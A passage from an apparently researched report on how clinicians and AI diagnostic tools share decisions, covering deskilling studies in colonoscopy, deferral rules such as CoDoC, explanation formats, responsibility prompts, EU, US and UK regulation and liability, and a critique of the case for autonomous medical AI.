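The missed adenomas may not have been the most dangerous ones. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy both before and after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change that would matter to patients.

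### A lost skill or a changed habit

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also explain their result partly by habit, suggesting that people who get used to support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on.

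Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who can rely on the software to spot polyps practise spotting them less and put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the software is off or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish figures don't show that the endoscopists got better at anything else.

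The distinction matters because a doctor could correct a careless habit within days of noticing it, but would need retraining to recover a lost skill. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists across 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

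| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced group found more with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the study could have missed a real loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software also hadn't helped them, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced group had more than a year of ordinary practice between the first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.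 And because the study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, it wouldn't have detected a decline in finding smaller ones.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once endoscopists stop using the software.

A Japanese study doesn't fit that explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its endoscopists, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without it. Their detection rate without AI didn't decline. It kept rising among those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived, and didn't change significantly among the rest. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the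 number of endoscopists as 53.

The study had no endoscopists who never used AI, so the good detectors might have improved just as much, or more, without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* therefore goes too far in calling the study the first robust evidence that long-term AI use doesn't deskill endoscopists. The editorial does note that the study took place at one centre and that the team included developers of the software.

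Together, these three studies make a large and lasting loss of skill look unlikely among experienced endoscopists, but a smaller or temporary loss is still quite possible. None of the studies randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI and then tested them unaided. They also cover only one skill, spotting growths on video. A doctor who lets a language model list the possible diagnoses would lose practice at a quite different skill.

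### Never acquiring the skill

Experienced endoscopists can lose a skill they stop practising, but a trainee who has always had software draw a green box around each polyp may never learn to find polyps without it. This would be harder to notice, because the trainee has no earlier record for comparison. In a letter printed beside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps.

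The only direct comparison among these studies points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six Polish endoscopists did alone, without AI. Three had trained with AI and three without it, and each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies.

| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
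|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Found at least one sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Found at least one advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Sessile lesions are easy to overlook, so the result in the second row is especially encouraging. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the first group learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly from frequent alerts during training. That group did spend about a minute longer on the inspection, but the time was missing for 38% of patients.

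The comparison is less solid than its 6,000 patients suggest, because it involved only six trainees. The paper cites earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap could easily arise because the three who trained with AI happened to be more careful. The study is still useful evidence that training with AI doesn't inevitably leave endoscopists unable to manage without it.

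What a trainee learns probably depends on when the software gives its advice. The German trainee teachers who improved with AI feedback had written their own diagnosis first. A trainee who sees the answer first gets much less practice at working it out.

### What this means for teachers

Teachers face the same three risks, but we can't assume the evidence from medicine applies to them. None of the school trials in earlier sections recorded what a teacher thought of a pupil before the software's diagnosis appeared, so none can show how often teachers gave up a right judgement or kept a wrong one. Approval rates, like those of the tutors who supervised LearnLM, can't show this either.

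In some ways teachers are better placed than radiologists to resist a wrong suggestion. A teacher who doubts the AI's suggestion that a pupil is adding the denominators can ask him to work through another sum, and she sees him again the next day. The Lumilo glasses also showed examples of errors, which let teachers check suggestions in a way that the BI-RADS suggestions made difficult.

Marking essays is closer to the mammography experiment. An AI mark of 14 out of 20 could act as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls later judgements towards it, and a teacher who would have given 11 might settle on 13. No later test will show the teacher that 11 was right, whereas follow-up tests can show a radiologist that the software misled her. The teacher may therefore go on for years trusting a system that marks one kind of pupil too harshly.

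Dratsch and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give one group of teachers a set of essays with AI marks, some secretly raised and others lowered, and give a second group the same essays without marks. The second group would provide the unaided comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. Testing for lost skill would take longer, because some teachers would need to work with a diagnostic dashboard for a year and others without one. Both groups would then explain pupils' mistakes from their written work alone. Including newly qualified teachers would show whether those who start with a dashboard ever learn to do this without it.

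## Which ways of sharing the work get better decisions?

In most studies, a person saw an AI's answer and had to choose between it and their own. Many chose badly, so researchers have tried other ways of sharing the work. A hospital can give some cases to the software and the rest to clinicians, change how the advice is presented, state who is responsible for a mistake, or change whether the clinician or the software assesses a case first. Apart from trials in breast screening, most tests of these ideas used stored records or written cases.

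### Passing each case to the software or the clinician

Learning to defer means using past cases to train a rule that sends each new case either to the AI or to a person. In an invented example, a hospital's software scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for tuberculosis and counts scores above 50 as positive. The hospital has 1,000 past X-rays with the software's score, a radiologist's independent reading and the true diagnosis.

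| Software's score | X-rays | Software right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 600 | 594 | 582 |
| 20 to 80 | 300 | 210 | 255 |
| Above 80 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 899 | 927 |

Suppose the hospital accepts the software's answer for scores below 20 or above 80, and sends the 300 X-rays in between to the radiologist. If new cases resemble the old ones, the two together get 944 right (594 + 255 + 95), more than either gets alone, and the radiologist reads 300 X-rays instead of 1,000. Nobody has to decide on the spot whether to trust the software, because the hospital has already worked out whether the software or the radiologist is more accurate at each score.

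*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a method of this kind. CoDoC needs only the software's scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without altering the product.

The invented example treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but CoDoC lets the hospital weight them differently. When the software's answer is "disease", passing the case to the clinician helps if the clinician would clear a healthy patient and harms if the clinician would clear a sick one. When the answer is "no disease", passing it on helps if the clinician would catch a missed case and harms if the clinician would raise a false alarm. CoDoC estimates these benefits and harms at each score and passes on the cases where the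 benefits are larger. Few patients with cancer have any given score, so it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, several pairs of thresholds can fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones.

The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two human readers, with a third opinion where needed, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC passed only the uncertain cases to the human readers, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%, and human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The software alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the human readers.

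CoDoC can't help if clinicians' judgments add nothing to the AI's. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it raised the specificity of three commercial AI systems by 2 to 5 percentage points but didn't improve the two strongest systems tested. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained it on the test cases and allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores in which it would pass cases to clinicians. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on those two systems, so no rule based only on their scores would have done much better.

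A simpler rule sends clinicians the cases where the software's prediction is uncertain, without considering the clinicians' track record. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches and found this one promising, including on images unlike those in the training data. But the rule could send clinicians cases that they are even more likely than the software to get wrong.

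### Cases that nobody reads

In the invented example, nobody looks at 700 of the 1,000 X-rays. For those patients, the only human decision is the choice of 20 and 80 as thresholds, made before they arrived. The software is wrong about six of the 600 patients with low scores, and some of those six may go home with untreated tuberculosis. Asking a radiologist to sign off all 700 results wouldn't change this unless she opened the images and had the time and authority to disagree.

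A hospital can save work and still have a person check every case. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI sorted women by risk, but at least one person still read each woman's scans.

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, software classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial put 31,301 women's mammograms through both this procedure and ordinary double reading. With the AI procedure, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, their workload was 63.6% lower and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the procedure did not meet the trial's criterion for keeping recalls acceptably close to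 the usual rate.

The AI support must have helped radiologists find the extra cancers in the images they read, since leaving images unread can't find any. The trial's design also protected the women, because ordinary double reading could still catch a cancer in an image that the software had classified as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the German programme if nobody had read the examinations the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, close to the actual gain of about 18%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists therefore found few extra cancers by reading those examinations, although the calculation doesn't include cancers that both they and the software missed.

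Where the software enters the process also affects how much work it saves. Roy, Sossavi and Molière reviewed such arrangements in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* and concluded that using software to sort scans by risk consistently halves radiologists' workload. Replacing the second reader with software may save less, because people then have to resolve disagreements between the software and the first reader.

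### What clinicians do when the software withholds its answer

Simulations like those of CoDoC assume that clinicians handle a case passed to them as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians and written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three, and each disease had its own treatment.

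The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of certain predictions, about 89% of which were wrong. The table covers only the diseases for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction to be withheld.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
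| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the predictions were withheld, the clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but they still left out more needed ones. Some may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it didn't mean this. Others may have concentrated on the diseases for which the AI did give a prediction. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the share of needed treatments left out was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the rest. But the clinicians with this experience were also older and more often physicians, so the experience may not be the reason.

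A real system would probably do worse than the one Jabbour and colleagues tested, because they used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. Their result shows that a hospital should test a deferral rule with its own clinicians before relying on a simulation. It doesn't show that CoDoC would fail, since CoDoC hands whole cases to clinicians.

### Should the clinician see the AI's answer too?

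A rule can also have a third option of passing the case to a clinician along with the AI's answer. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested this on stored readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with AI were each right about 92% of the time. A rule that chose only between the AI and unaided radiologists did no better. With the third option, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists handled 38% of the cases.

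The rule did just as well when given only the type of finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, as when also given the AI's output. It seems to reflect who is good at which finding rather than which images are hard, and a hospital could write that down as a short list. But the researchers had to pool the opinions of up to ten radiologists into one, so the result may not hold for individual radiologists. They repeated the test on two larger sets of X-rays, but had to simulate the AI-guided readings.

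Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, described earlier, radiologists benefited from patient information that the AI lacked, but weighed the AI's predictions badly. The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists correct this mistake, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist using AI.

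In a fact-checking experiment that supports the same conclusion, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, where showing them the AI's prediction added almost nothing. Sun and colleagues' large gain should therefore be replicated with individual radiologists before a hospital relies on it.

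### Explanations

If clinicians are going to see the AI's answer, an explanation might help them judge it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for advice from GPT-4. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw the advice in one of the formats.

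| Format of the advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five, with short reasons | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, reasoned step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column are for different kinds of explanation, since GPT-4 sometimes gave sound reasons alongside a wrong diagnosis.

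Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that step-by-step reasoning helped because it let radiologists check the advice. Radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often when it came with hardly any explanation as when it came with step-by-step reasoning. They also followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning behind it was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%), which suggests that few were checking the steps.

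Some of the gain came from GPT-4 itself, which gave more right answers when it had to reason step by step. In an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It kept an advantage in another analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was right.

The evidence against the ranked list looks stronger, because radiologists followed its wrong first answers much more often than those in the other formats. A doctor who sees five named diseases may assume the list is complete and stop considering others. But the first answer was wrong on only seven cases, compared with four or five in the other formats, so a few unusually convincing mistakes could explain much of the difference. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so even the best format produced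 augmentation but not complementarity.

In an earlier trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and several of the same colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explaining the predictions by highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model didn't significantly reduce the harm from the biased predictions. An explanation helps a clinician catch a wrong answer only if the clinician can tell that the explanation is bad.

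### Telling doctors who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether statements about responsibility change how doctors use AI advice. They randomly assigned 105 Chinese doctors to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

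| What the researchers told the doctors | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full: the doctor alone is responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal: the doctor and the AI share responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic: a reminder of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The dynamic group beat the control group by 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling doctors that they alone were responsible made no detectable difference. The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, but its confidence clearly matched its accuracy less closely.

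The dynamic message also prompted doctors to check their diagnosis again, and that prompt might have helped even without any mention of responsibility. A fifth group told only to "please check again" would have tested this. Doctors in the dynamic and equal groups revised their answers about equally often, so the difference between them seems to come from which answers they changed. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made doctors less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

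The confidence figures are hard to interpret. Liu and Wu score each diagnosis 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define the gap as the difference between that score and the doctor's confidence, from 0 to 1. If they had averaged this over individual diagnoses, a gap of 0.04 would mean that doctors had at most 14% confidence in their wrong answers, even if they were certain of all their right ones. That seems too low, so they probably compared each doctor's average confidence with that doctor's average accuracy.

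The whole session took about ten minutes, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). Doctors spent less than a minute on each case and could not harm a patient or be sued. A reminder that works ten times in one short session may also lose its effect after a month of daily use, as other alerts have. The trial gives a good reason to test prompts that appear when the doctor and the AI disagree, but it provides little evidence about how legal responsibility affects doctors in practice.

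### Who goes first, and who advises whom

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared serial help, where doctors answer before seeing the AI's advice, with concurrent help, where they have it from the start. The study used 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related diseases and PULSE, a system that combines a language model with searches of the medical literature.

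| | Right first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Residents alone (average) | 23% |
| Junior specialists alone (average) | 35% |
| Five junior specialists, serial help | 48% to 56% |
| Three other junior specialists, concurrent help | 45% to 60% |
| Three residents, concurrent help | 49% to 62% |
| PULSE alone | 57% |
| One senior specialist alone | 66% |

When specialists saw PULSE's advice only as a separate last step (serial help), their final answers were right and wrong on mostly the same cases as PULSE's, and none of the five did better than PULSE alone. Specialists who had the advice from the start (concurrent help) differed from PULSE more often, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. This is surprising, because people might be expected to follow advice more closely when they see it early. Perhaps doctors treat advice that comes last as a correction to accept, and advice they have from the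 start as one more source of information.

But only 11 doctors took part, and different doctors worked in each mode. The study has no unaided scores for those who got concurrent help, so it can't show how much the help improved their scores. Everett and colleagues' randomised trial is better evidence on timing. It found little difference in total scores between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who saw it second. A hospital can therefore choose the order for other reasons, such as maintaining doctors' skills or recording their unaided view.

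Advice can also go from doctors to the AI. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues gave five language models 35 complex cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians listed possible diagnoses, then saw the list from the best model, OpenAI's o1. Their revised lists were more accurate. The researchers also gave the models the physicians' lists. Lists pooled from several physicians made the models more accurate, but a list from one physician sometimes made a model less accurate.

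Pooling several doctors' independent lists of diagnoses probably helps because the doctors seldom all make the same mistake. A model given only one doctor's list can repeat that doctor's mistake, much as Everett and colleagues' system often repeated the diagnoses it received. Pooling takes several doctors' time, so it suits a puzzling inpatient case better than a routine appointment.

### What clinics could adopt, and what teachers have tried

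Sorting by risk has the best support, because screening programmes have tested it on tens of thousands of women. It suits work where most people are healthy and software can score every case. For other diagnoses, a reasonable design would record the clinician's own answer first, then have the software show one diagnosis with reasons and flag any disagreement. The evidence for each part comes from small experiments with written cases, and none of these studies tested the parts together.

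Teachers have tried some of these arrangements. The Lumilo glasses directed teachers to pupils who needed help, online tutors approved or edited LearnLM's drafts, and trainee teachers in Germany answered before the AI gave feedback. None of the school studies in earlier sections tested a deferral rule, a statement about responsibility or a prompt when the teacher and the AI disagreed.

A deferral rule would be hard to build for pupil diagnosis because it needs many past cases with a known right answer, which schools rarely have. It would be much easier to prompt the teacher to tap the names of pupils she thinks are stuck before the dashboard shows its own list of struggling pupils. The screen would then highlight only the pupils on whom her list and the software's differed, and she could give each of them one more question to find out which was right.

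## Must a human keep the final decision, and should one?

No general rule in Europe or the United States requires a human to make every diagnosis. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a human making the diagnosis. Sánchez describes its main trial, in which the software examined 900 people with diabetes and no specialist checked its answers. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. Patients who test positive are sent to an eye specialist, so a human still decides on treatment.

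Most of the relevant laws either require that a person be able to intervene or determine who pays when a patient is harmed. Both are weaker than reserving the decision for a human.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists four such uses in education: deciding who is admitted, evaluating what pupils have learned (including when the result steers what they learn next), assessing what level of education a person should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. A tutoring program that estimates mastery and picks the next exercise probably falls under the second. Software that predicts which pupils will drop out is harder to place, because the list doesn't mention it.

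The Act exempts listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people, which roughly means automatically evaluating someone's behaviour or other personal characteristics. A dashboard that rates individual pupils would therefore be hard to exempt, even though a teacher decides what to do with the ratings.

Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic software already needs that assessment.

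Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the hospital or school to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article requires a person to make each decision, so a system could decide thousands of cases by itself and still comply if competent people could monitor it and intervene.

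Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice, although the knee radiologists and the kidney specialists lost far more correct answers that way than by accepting bad advice.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for the uses in Annex III, including education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. However, a ban on schools using AI to infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons.

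### Decisions that software makes alone

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Moving a child to a special class would probably qualify, while choosing her next fractions exercise would not. The right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or a law authorises the decision, but these are narrower for health data.

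Having a person sign every decision doesn't necessarily take those decisions outside Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a school that almost always followed a risk score might be making automated decisions even if a head teacher signed each one, though the case wasn't about schools. British law now requires "meaningful human involvement" for a decision not to count as solely automated, but leaves open how much attention is enough. It is unclear, for instance, whether the 16 seconds that German radiologists typically spent on a mammogram tagged as normal would count.

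The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation when the AI amendment took effect in July.

### The FDA's test: can the doctor check the reasons?

In the United States, Congress decided in 2016 that some decision support software isn't a medical device, which puts it outside the FDA's device rules. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. The CITI Program lists the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

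1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that marks mammograms or reads heart tracings fails the first condition, even if a doctor can easily check its results. A chatbot that reads typed notes and suggests a diagnosis to a doctor could meet all four. According to Hooper Lundy, an American law firm, the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, rather than several, and meets the other conditions.

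The FDA says software meant for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition, because a doctor with no time to read the software's reasons can't review them. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". A sepsis alert seems clearly to qualify, but it's less clear whether a drug interaction warning in a busy clinic does.

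For exempt software, the doctor's review largely takes the place of the regulator's, which is a lot to expect of it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasons were faulty as when they were sound. The fourth condition requires only that the software be intended to let doctors check its reasons, whether or not they do.

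### Rules for judging pupils

Outside the AI Act, most rules about judging pupils are older than the software. American special-education law forbids schools to decide that a child has a disability on the basis of a single measure. A school could use the result of an eye-tracking test for dyslexia as evidence, but couldn't classify a child by that result alone. The law also requires a parent's consent before the first evaluation.

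In England, the exam regulator Ofqual said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its rules. Those rules cover formal qualifications. No comparable rule applies to a teacher who lets software mark homework, and such a rule would be odd, since the teacher can correct a wrong mark the next day.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose software marks a chest X-ray as normal, the doctor agrees and a tumour goes untreated. Another doctor wrongly dismisses a tumour that the software flagged. English courts would apply the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, to both doctors. Under this test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided that their view withstands logical analysis.

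The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and other experts, applied these principles to AI in a legal statement in July 2026. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding, but it is the fullest guide so far. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains what it means for medicine. A doctor who doesn't understand the tool, or doesn't properly oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence, but one who sensibly relies on a good tool and is misled may not be negligent. Failing to use AI can also be negligent. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumours.

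The patient must also prove that the mistake caused the harm. If the doctor never used the software, the patient has to show what it would probably have found, which is difficult if the hospital has since updated it or if it gives different answers each time. If the doctor saw a correct warning and rejected it, the warning is already in the record. A rejected warning may therefore be easier to use as evidence in court than a failure to use the software. Doctors who know this could start accepting warnings they would have rejected, which would make patients safer only if those warnings were mostly right.

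If the doctor wasn't negligent, the patient may have nobody to sue except the developer. British product liability law dates from 1987 and fits software badly. The law firm Clyde & Co thinks a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product but a chatbot might not. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product.

Hospitals have less room to avoid liability. An NHS trust has a duty to its patients that it can't pass to anyone else, so it probably can't escape a claim by arguing that the software was defective, though it can try to recover the money from the supplier afterwards. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, expects patients to sue the organisation that treated them far more often than they sue the developer. It confirms in its AI guidance that its schemes cover NHS care involving AI.

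The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has warned that courts could hold a doctor wholly liable for an AI's error. Patient Safety Learning describes one of the society's examples, in which software wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin and the patient bleeds severely. The warning probably matters most to doctors who also treat patients privately, because the NHS indemnity schemes cover claims arising from NHS care.

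NHS Resolution says no court decision has yet settled how the standard of care applies to AI. It describes AI as still relatively new in claims and asks hospitals to report possible cases early. It also advises clinicians to record why they followed or overrode AI, and hospitals to record which version of each tool was in use. These records would help researchers as well as lawyers, since they would show how often each kind of disagreement between clinician and AI led to a good outcome. But in the Aberdeen study, most reviews of the AI's recommendations took 30 seconds or less, so writing down the reasons could easily take longer than the review.

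Schools can face similar claims. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords upheld damages for a woman after an educational psychologist failed to diagnose her dyslexia when she was at school. A psychologist might face the same kind of claim for dismissing a correct flag from a screening tool, or for relying on a poor tool to rule dyslexia out. But a teacher is very unlikely to be sued for misjudging which pupils need help with denominators that day.

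### The argument for letting AI decide alone

Laws and professional guidance usually assume that a supervising human makes care safer. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla challenged this in the medical journal *JAMA*, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser on health policy. The argument has roughly this form:

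1. AI alone already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving while doctors who use it may lose skill.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI, because they spoil some of its right answers.
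4. So AI alone is likely to provide better care in these tasks than either doctors or doctors with AI.

The paper predicts that such systems will be ready for some kinds of medical work by 2030. To support the third premise, it cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments and Goh and colleagues' trial, in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the doctors using it.

Two of the four authors could profit if they are right. Fitt Insider's *AI advances autonomous healthcare* reports that Vinod Khosla backs OpenAI and that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that one of them has invested in the other's AI clinic company. These financial interests are a reason to check how they selected their evidence, but they don't make the argument wrong.

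### What the evidence for the premises is worth

Two comparisons of AI with doctors appear to support the first premise. Epocrates reports that OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians. But the physicians worked on only some of those cases, so the comparison isn't fair unless their cases were typical of the rest. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care doctors.

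Nearly all this evidence comes from written cases or simulations. According to a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), studies comparing AI with doctors have the same limitation and don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. This gap is especially serious for getting information from patients, because a written case already contains the information and an actor playing a patient has learned what to reveal when asked.

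The authors make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI together work best because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists. The exception is consistent with their third premise, which applies only where AI is better. But it raises a doubt about their first premise, because radiology is the field where researchers have most often tested AI on real patients' images, and the authors see no reliable lead there. Interpreting images may be harder for AI than reasoning about symptoms, or AI's lead in the other tasks might also shrink if researchers tested AI on ordinary patients.

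A review of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. The authors dismiss it because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, which is reasonable, since current models are much stronger. But most of the 106 experiments behind their third premise are even older. They would do better to cite the 2026 update on generative AI, which found the same pattern as those experiments.

The claim that doctors lose skill has weaker support. It fits the Polish colonoscopy study, but the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no such loss. The second premise doesn't depend on this claim, because the gap will widen if AI keeps improving and doctors' skills stay the same.

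### Can doctors learn when to overrule?

The third premise is true of many experiments, but it doesn't have to hold in every case, since a reviewer may still correct more of the AI's mistakes than she adds. As the AI gets better, she must add fewer mistakes for her review to reduce the total. The table shows this for a reviewer who catches half of the AI's mistakes in 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| AI's accuracy | AI's mistakes | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she can spoil before accuracy falls |
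|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

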